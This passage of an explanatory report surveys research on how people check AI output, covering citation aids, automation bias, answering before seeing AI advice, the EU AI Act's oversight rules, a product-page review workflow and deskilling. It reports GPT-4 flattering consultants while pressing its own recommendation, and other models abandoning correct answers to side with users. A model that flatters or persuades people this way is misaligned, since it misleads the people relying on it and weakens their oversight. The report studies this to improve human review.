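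Their assistant finds the relevant pages in the case file and copies out the passages that bear on a requirement. Software then searches for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the AI model recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the quotations in the original pages.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement, on average, and 25.9% faster. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

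The improvement came partly from fewer false alarms. For the requirement covering the date of the last payment and whether the company had sued in time, 32 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect. Students without help caught about 29 of these defects and wrongly rejected about 42 of the 172 sound claims, while students with the assistant caught about 31 and wrongly rejected about 23. Defects were rarer for other requirements, and two requirements had none, so the experiment measures overall accuracy better than it measures how well students catch defects. For the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught one fewer of the 19 defects than students without it.

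Several differences could explain why this assistant did better than the ones in Shi and colleagues' study. The answer was usually somewhere in about 55 pages, and confirming a quotation is much quicker than finding it. The assistant was also right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, while Shi and colleagues deliberately picked questions that AI models often get wrong. The law students had training and a checklist. Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without citations, so their experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed.

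Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the effect of evidence more directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, then showed different parts of its output to different groups of people. Their analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

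People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. Overall, accuracy improved only for people who saw the search results and quotations without the reasoning and verdict.

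This fits the translation study, in which people did better with material to compare than with an AI model's opinion. So the shop owner should ask an assistant to "find every clause about how long the contract lasts and quote it with a translation", instead of asking whether the contract is safe to sign.

The benefit may not last. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, after participants had more practice, those without help had become much more accurate. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with its confidence score made people less accurate. An employer who buys an assistant for beginners should test it again once they have more experience.

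### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

A user who does not trust an AI answer may look the subject up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that this can strengthen belief in a wrong answer. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated which was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and learned that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using AI. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

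GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who had GPT-4's research questions answered 73% correctly, and the others answered 74% correctly. After about 16 hours of research by each participant, neither group was more accurate than if it had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after their research than before. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The AI-written research questions did not prevent this rise in confidence. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions written for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

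Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. Without a group that researched the questions first, the experiment cannot show how much the answer influenced them and how much the subjects were simply too difficult. (A later section covers forming a view before seeing the AI's.)

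The shop owner could spend an evening reading English articles about supply contracts and never come across a Portuguese rule on ending them early, so finding nothing wrong there would prove very little. Before searching, it helps to write down what a fault would look like and where someone would have recorded it. If the owner cannot say either, more searching will probably increase their confidence without helping them find a fault.

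### Challenging the AI model

Users with no other evidence often try to check an AI model's output by questioning the model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues on 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, a problem much like the brand exercise in the earlier experiment. The researchers examined all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts.

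When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation or pointed out a problem, it usually produced more figures and arguments for the same recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologised, praised their questions and promised to be more careful, but kept its recommendation. Randazzo says that users end up persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Walsh does not report how many consultants changed their minds, so the article is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded than of how often it persuaded them. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the problem had a correct answer.

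Other experiments found the opposite. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o, the best of the nine models tested, kept a correct answer in only 27.32% of cases after three rounds of misleading arguments. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models sided with the user 84.5% of the time after one casual style of objection, but only 56.1% of the time after a fully argued one. The consultants may have got a different result because they mostly asked GPT-4 to defend its answer, while these experiments pushed models towards another one.

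A user learns little about whether an answer is right by watching a model defend it or give it up. It is more useful to ask for something to check outside the conversation, such as a page number, a calculation or a test.

The same applies to an AI critic, a system that looks for faults in another system's output. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier research in which CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. As with the bug reports Leike describes, a critic's complaint is most useful to the owner of the booking site if it comes with a test, such as "Log in as a second customer, open this address, and the first customer's phone number will appear."

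### Combining human and AI verdicts

An organisation can collect a person's verdict and the AI model's verdict separately and then choose between them, instead of showing the person the model's answer. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and people working without help were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between them would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

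Real rules fell far short of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, answer source and confidence measure. Even with the best-performing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever source was better alone. Choosing well is hard because it requires identifying which answers are wrong, which is the original problem.

Jain and colleagues had more success with a simple rule. They used the fact-checker's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several people otherwise. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. The combination reached 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations. The rule worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people were more accurate than the fact-checker when its confidence was low. The researchers chose the 62% threshold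 using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion in another fact-checking experiment. The best arrangement left cases to the AI when its confidence was high and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing those people the AI's estimate added almost nothing. Participants relied on the AI too little, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

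An organisation that wants to copy this needs past cases with known answers, to check whether the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. It also needs people who are better than the AI on uncertain cases. The shop owner is not better than the AI at Portuguese contracts, and a second AI model is an imperfect substitute for someone who is. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and Gemini tended to go wrong on the same items. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Agreement between two AI models on a translation is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an AI model and a competent person.

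### Bringing in a qualified person

A qualified person can check what the user cannot, without doing the whole job. The Portuguese lawyer needs the Portuguese text, the English terms the owner agreed with the pottery, and a question such as "Does this commit the shop to anything that is not in the English?" An engineer can check who can see customers' details and leave the colours and class descriptions to the owner.

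When there are many outputs, a user with a good aid can decide which ones need an expert. Suppose a charity translates 100 leaflets and 10 have a serious mistake. Suppose also that staff who cannot read the translations use a question table, catching 65% of the bad leaflets and wrongly flagging 15% of the good ones. Their average accuracy on an equal mix of good and bad leaflets would be 75%, close to what Ki and colleagues measured. On average, they would send 20 leaflets to a bilingual reviewer, 6.5 of them bad, and approve the other 80, of which 3.5 would be bad.

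This cuts the reviewer's work by four-fifths and lets through about a third of the serious mistakes. That may be acceptable for leaflets about a summer fair, but the charity should send all 100 to the reviewer if they are about medicine doses.

Expert help can also require the user to give up some privacy. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 16.5% of the diary entries contained sensitive content, such as medical or financial details or people's faces. A blind person may not want to show a prescription or a bank letter to a volunteer on a video call. For the tablets, a pharmacist who already knows the prescription is a better choice than a stranger who can only read the label.

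### Limiting the use or declining it

If none of these remedies is available, the user can still limit the tool to tasks where a missed fault would do little harm. A blind person can rely on the app to tell two shirts apart, but wait for the pharmacist to check a tablet before taking it. The shop owner can use machine translation to ask the pottery which glazes it offers, since clearing up a misunderstanding would take only another email.

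The booking site could go online as a timetable with no customer accounts, and an established booking service could handle names and payments. The owner's site would then hold nothing worth stealing. This would remove the most harmful faults without anyone having to find them.

The owner can ask the pottery to agree to an English version of the contract, governed by English law, so that the solicitor who handled the shop's lease could review it. If the pottery refuses and a Portuguese lawyer costs too much, the owner can decline the long-term contract and buy a single batch of dishes, paying on delivery.

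## Keeping the reviewer alert and independent

A reviewer who has the knowledge and evidence to judge an output can still approve a faulty one, as some of the consultants did when they accepted GPT-4's wrong answer in the brand exercise. The Portuguese lawyer could find the five-year term in the shop owner's contract, but might miss it on a Friday afternoon after reviewing forty contracts with nothing wrong in them.

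After choosing a capable reviewer, an organisation therefore has to design the review so that the reviewer keeps looking for faults and reaches their own verdict.

### Why attention falls

When faults are rare, most of a reviewer's rejections can be mistakes. Suppose 2% of a firm's generated letters have a serious fault. A reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound letters. Out of 1,000 letters, the reviewer rightly rejects 16 and wrongly rejects 98, so about one rejection in seven is correct. The reviewer soon hears about the 98, because colleagues have to redo or defend sound letters, but may never hear about a missed fault. The easiest way to stop the complaints is to reject fewer letters, but then the reviewer also catches fewer faults.

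A run of good outputs also builds trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the ten good suggestions at the start.

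Trust may also return quickly after a failure. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

A heavy workload makes both problems worse. Reviewers who don't have time for all their work have to skip something, and since nearly everything they see is sound, skipping part of a check usually does no harm they notice.

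Approving is also easier than refusing. In many systems a reviewer can approve with one click, but has to explain a refusal, wait for a new version and check it. In the data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check.

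### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which is any arrangement that makes people think before they accept a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support for having people answer before they see an AI's suggestion. Its 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The main comparison combined all three designs, so it is only partial evidence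 for answering first.

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested answering first more directly, and it did not help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes its 48 German-speaking participants as physicians. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

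Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, each shown with a picture of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half of the recordings were abnormal. The researchers told participants that an AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests and would make a recommendation for each recording, but they had edited the recommendations to get worse over time. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

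Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, but in the last ten recordings, the people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. All of the AI's recommendations in the last ten were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the people who answered first ended up agreeing with a wrong recommendation nearly half the time.

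Participants' unaided first answers stayed roughly as accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, these were more accurate than their final answers, so on balance participants made their answers worse by revising them.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell earlier in the experiment than their trust in the AI did, although those answers were no less accurate. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

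The trial is harsher than most real work, since few systems go from good to always wrong within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. A participant who disagreed with the AI could only replay the same recording, while a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient or order another test. But these limits do not explain why answering first gave so little protection.

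### When revising an answer helps

A simple formula shows when a second look at the AI's answer is useful. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The change in the reviewer's accuracy after seeing the AI's answer is:

**(1 − h)as − h(1 − a)y**

- **h** is the share of the reviewer's first answers that are right.
- **a** is the share of the AI's answers that are right.
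- **s** is the chance that a reviewer who is wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
- **y** is the chance that a reviewer who is right gives way to the AI's wrong answer.

For example, suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and gives way in half of each kind of disagreement, so s and y are both 0.5. The reviewer's accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points if the AI is right 90% of the time, but falls by 12.5 points if the AI is right only 50% of the time. Reviewers who give way equally often in both kinds of disagreement gain only if the AI is more accurate than they are.

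Answering first is therefore not enough. It also has to make reviewers hold on to their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones, and they usually need further evidence to tell which are which.

Keeping the first answers on record also lets a supervisor track how often reviewers disagree with the AI, which could reveal a malfunction that individual reviewers miss. In the same example, the reviewer and the AI disagree on 30% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and on 50% when its accuracy falls to 50%. These rates come from a calculation. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a system, but they suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to share the job of detecting malfunctions.

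### Teachers and the "AI" label

Who a recommendation is said to come from can also affect how closely a reviewer checks it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 given to a student's work. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Each teacher was randomly told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

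When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave a final mark 1.4 points away from the fair one, on average. An AI label increased this gap by about 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained without it. Teachers had a list that practically gave them the right mark, but those who thought they were checking a colleague still missed it by 1.4 or 1.9 points, depending on the version. Every version included a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how well teachers would have graded without one.

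Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the AI's perceived competence. This explanation has less support than the main result, because the teachers answered questions about competence only after giving their marks, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. They may also have seen strictness as rigorous in a machine but unfair in a colleague.

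The extra deference appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. An employer should not assume that the staff who are keenest on AI will check it most closely.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Reviewers may do better if they are told which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

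One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, a cue meant to influence choices without restricting them. The nudge included ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings from three other AI models. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

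This is encouraging, but the physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also gave them a second opinion from three other models, so the improvement may have come partly from that information rather than from closer attention.

Training alone did not stop faulty AI advice from lowering physicians' scores in an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

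A warning system can also make reviewers careless about whatever it does not mark. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put less effort into checking a claim when the AI's prediction looked confident, and the absence of a warning might have the same effect.

Suppose a reviewer without highlights catches 50% of faults. With highlights, the reviewer catches 90% of faults inside marked passages but only 10% of those outside, because they no longer read the rest closely. If the software marks 70% of all faults, the overall catch rate rises to 66%. If it marks only 30%, the catch rate falls to 34%. With these invented numbers, highlights lower the catch rate when they cover less than half of the faults. Buyers should therefore ask what share of faults the tool marks, and how many sound passages it also marks.

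The reviewer also has to be able to use the highlights. The physicians had the medical knowledge to question a doubtful recommendation, while the participants in Ki and colleagues' study could not read the Spanish words that the software highlighted.

### How ordinary users decide when to check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* describes how people say they check AI output when no employer has designed a review for them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or not at all.

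People checked when the subject was important, when the output was for work, or when a mistake might embarrass them. Some didn't check because little depended on the answer or because checking would use up the time AI had saved. A few checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool. About a quarter compared answers with other sources, such as a search engine.

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This is reasonable for visible faults, but silent faults give no such sign, as Kelley and colleagues also point out. These people will therefore tend to check the wrong answers that are easiest to recognise.

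The survey also asked people to mark the words they liked and disliked in possible messages about AI. They preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy" to general statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know exactly how to check. Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, recommend that companies give specific advice instead of vague, repeated warnings.

Specific advice makes sense, but the survey measured only which messages people liked. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so popularity is a poor guide to whether a prompt works. An employer has to compare the share of errors reviewers catch with and without the prompt. A specific prompt such as "Compare the oven temperature with the manufacturer's data sheet" is probably worth testing before a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes".

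### Limits on volume and personal accountability

One way to prevent overwork is to limit the number of items each reviewer checks. None of the experiments in this section varied that number, so they don't support a particular limit. A team can set its own by dividing the hours available by the time a proper check takes. Any work beyond that limit has to wait or go to someone else.

There is more evidence for making reviewers answer for their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less automation bias in a simulated flying task when participants had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey also said they checked because they were responsible for the result, though they may check less often than they say.

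What reviewers are held accountable for affects how they review. A reviewer who has to explain late approvals but never wrong ones has good reason to approve quickly. Volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme created this incentive.

Dividing responsibility between two people can also weaken it, as may have happened with the invented judgment at the Crown Prosecution Service. Each important claim therefore needs one named person who has checked it. Naming that person only establishes whom to blame unless they also have enough time and the power to refuse.

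### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice, and compared answering first with displays that encouraged people to accept the advice. Schlicker and colleagues measured accuracy on all recordings, and both of their groups saw only a one-word recommendation. An intervention could reduce overreliance compared with a persuasive explanation but have no effect compared with a one-word recommendation.

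The measures also gave people different information. Physicians in the nudge trial saw a general accuracy figure, but also a traffic-light rating that gave them new information about the recommendation for each patient. Participants in the heart-sound trial learned nothing new by answering first, and the 96% accuracy figure gave them a reason to doubt themselves. This difference may explain why information about accuracy helped the physicians but apparently not the heart-sound participants, although no study has compared the two measures directly.

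Results also depend on which mistakes the reviewer is likely to accept. The AI label affected the teachers only when the mark was too harsh. An experiment with only lenient marks would have found no effect, while testing only harsh marks would have suggested that teachers defer to AI in general.

The most useful measures probably give the reviewer new evidence about the item and a reason to act on it. Support for this claim is thin, since it rests partly on comparing doctors, teachers and students who did very different tasks.

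### What European law asks of reviewers

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

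These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The separate duty to support staff in learning about AI still applies (Data Protection Report, 2026).

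Article 14 gives reviewers the means to disagree with the system but cannot ensure that they will. The participants in the heart-sound trial were free to overrule the AI on every recording, and the trained physicians in Pakistan had learned about its weaknesses.

Article 50(4), in contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

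Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a review counts only if one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is "cursory editorial approval", an automated review or an editorial policy that nobody applies. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer holds. A person or organisation must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them.

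This rule covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertisements and product descriptions, but not those that make claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. An AI-generated product page stating that a casserole dish's glaze contains no lead could therefore need a label or a proper review.

### A review step for 60 items a day

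Suppose a company sells kitchenware online and generates 60 product pages a day. Three employees know the products and have the manufacturers' data sheets. Trials suggest that a full check of one page takes ten minutes.

Checking 60 pages takes 600 minutes. A second check of 12 randomly chosen pages takes another 120, for a total of 12 hours, or four for each of the three reviewers. Each does 24 checks a day, in four one-hour sessions with other work in between. If one is ill, the other two check 40 pages, give eight of them a second check, and leave 20 for another day.

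The checks follow this order:

1. **Sort the pages.** Ordinary software puts pages that mention food safety, heat or electricity into the first sessions of the day, when the reviewers are fresh.
2. **Read the data sheet first.** Before opening the generated page, the reviewer writes down the product's materials, size, maximum oven temperature and safety information.
3. **Compare the page with the notes.** The reviewer then reads the rest of the page for claims that the data sheet does not support, and records a provisional verdict.
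4. **Show any automatic warnings.** The reviewer can change the verdict, but the provisional one stays on record.
5. **Approve, refuse or pass on.** To approve, the reviewer must confirm each important claim against the data sheet. To refuse, one click and a short reason are enough, and whoever requested the page has to correct it. A reviewer who cannot judge a page passes it to someone who can.
6. **Repeat some checks.** Software picks the 12 pages for a second check without telling the first reviewer which they are. Another reviewer checks them without seeing the first verdict, and the third settles any disagreement.
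7. **Publish the approved version.** If anyone uses AI to change the page afterwards, it goes back to step 2.

Reviewers can reject any page and can decline to do more than 24 checks a day. They have no target for approvals. If a manager wants to publish a page that a reviewer has rejected, the manager must approve it in their own name.

| Choice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Risky pages first | No direct evidence |
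| Data sheet before the generated page | Mixed: Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit from similar designs, and Schlicker and colleagues did not |
| Warnings for particular pages | Some support from Qazi and colleagues, in medicine |
| Warnings only after a provisional verdict | No direct evidence |
| Ten minutes a page, 24 checks a day, one-hour sessions | No direct evidence, so the team should adjust them to its own results |
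| Refusing takes less effort than approving | Indirect support from the data-labelling experiment |
| Second check of one page in five | A calculation, with no direct test |
| A named reviewer for each page | Support from Skitka and colleagues, in a flight simulation |
| Right to refuse pages and extra work | Cases in which reviewers lacked it, but no experiment |
| New review after an AI change | The European Commission's guidelines, which set a legal standard and do not measure catch rates |

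The second checks are a slow way to discover a problem. In a five-day week, they cover 60 of 300 pages. If the first reviewer has missed a fault on 2% of pages and the second reviewer catches half of these, there is only about a 45% chance of finding even one in a week. (Planted errors, which the next section covers, give an answer sooner.)

The team also needs a rule for when to stop publishing, since reviewers may not notice that the AI system has got worse. If they normally reject six of the 60 pages each day, they will reject 12 or more by chance on only about one day in 70. When they reject that many, the company should stop publishing new pages until someone finds out what changed.

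## Keeping reviewers skilled, and testing whether they catch faults

A review process that works today may fail in two years even if its rules stay the same, because reviewers can lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned plant operators could. If AI writes all of a kitchenware company's product pages, the reviewers who used to write them no longer practise writing, and their eventual replacements may never have written one.

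A manager may not notice either change, since the reviewers still approve and reject pages. An organisation therefore has to keep its reviewers in practice and test them with known faults.

### How people learn to recognise faults

People learn to recognize faults largely by making mistakes and working out what went wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

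Programmers working without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those using it. They also met more errors that came from misunderstanding how Trio works, rather than from typing slips. They did better on the quiz, especially on questions about finding errors in code, which are the closest to a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin think they learned more because they solved errors unaided. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of AI use.

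Reading code carefully may partly replace writing it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers who use AI, those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. One participant made a point of reading every function name to keep track of the generated code. A junior developer had submitted mostly AI-generated code and could not explain to colleagues why it was structured that way.

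### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,443 examinations done without AI, before and after its introduction, by 19 doctors who had each already done more than 2,000. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

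The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the centres' mix of patients and workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says this extra workload could explain the drop.

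With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. This could be because they had become less attentive even with AI, because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors were more rushed.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error extends down to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

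Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work alone again. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with experience. The research review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

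### Beginners who never start

The evidence from the programmers is stronger in one respect, because they were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster.

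How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
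| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups were tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, now an old model. Most of the programmers had at least four years' experience and were new only to Trio. The experiment therefore shows what people failed to learn in one session, not how a career with AI affects a programmer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports the concern with newer tools, finding that coding agents allowed students to finish tasks without understanding the code.

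AI does not always stop beginners from learning. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% afterwards, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI did better in later independent examinations than those who trained without it, though the study followed only six doctors. These results may differ from those in programming because colonoscopy AI points to a spot and leaves the doctor to examine it, while a coding assistant can do the entire task.

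Guidance can also affect how much people learn when they use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 students with no background in construction engineering reviewed material on the subject. On a test without AI, students who had used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. The gain over slides alone was 0.09 standard deviations for students who had used AI without guidance.

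The quality of work done with AI is a poor guide to who has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did better while they had it, but later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those linked to elite contest teams. So two people can submit equally good AI-assisted work but have very different skills, and a test without AI can help reveal the difference.

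### Fears that nobody has measured

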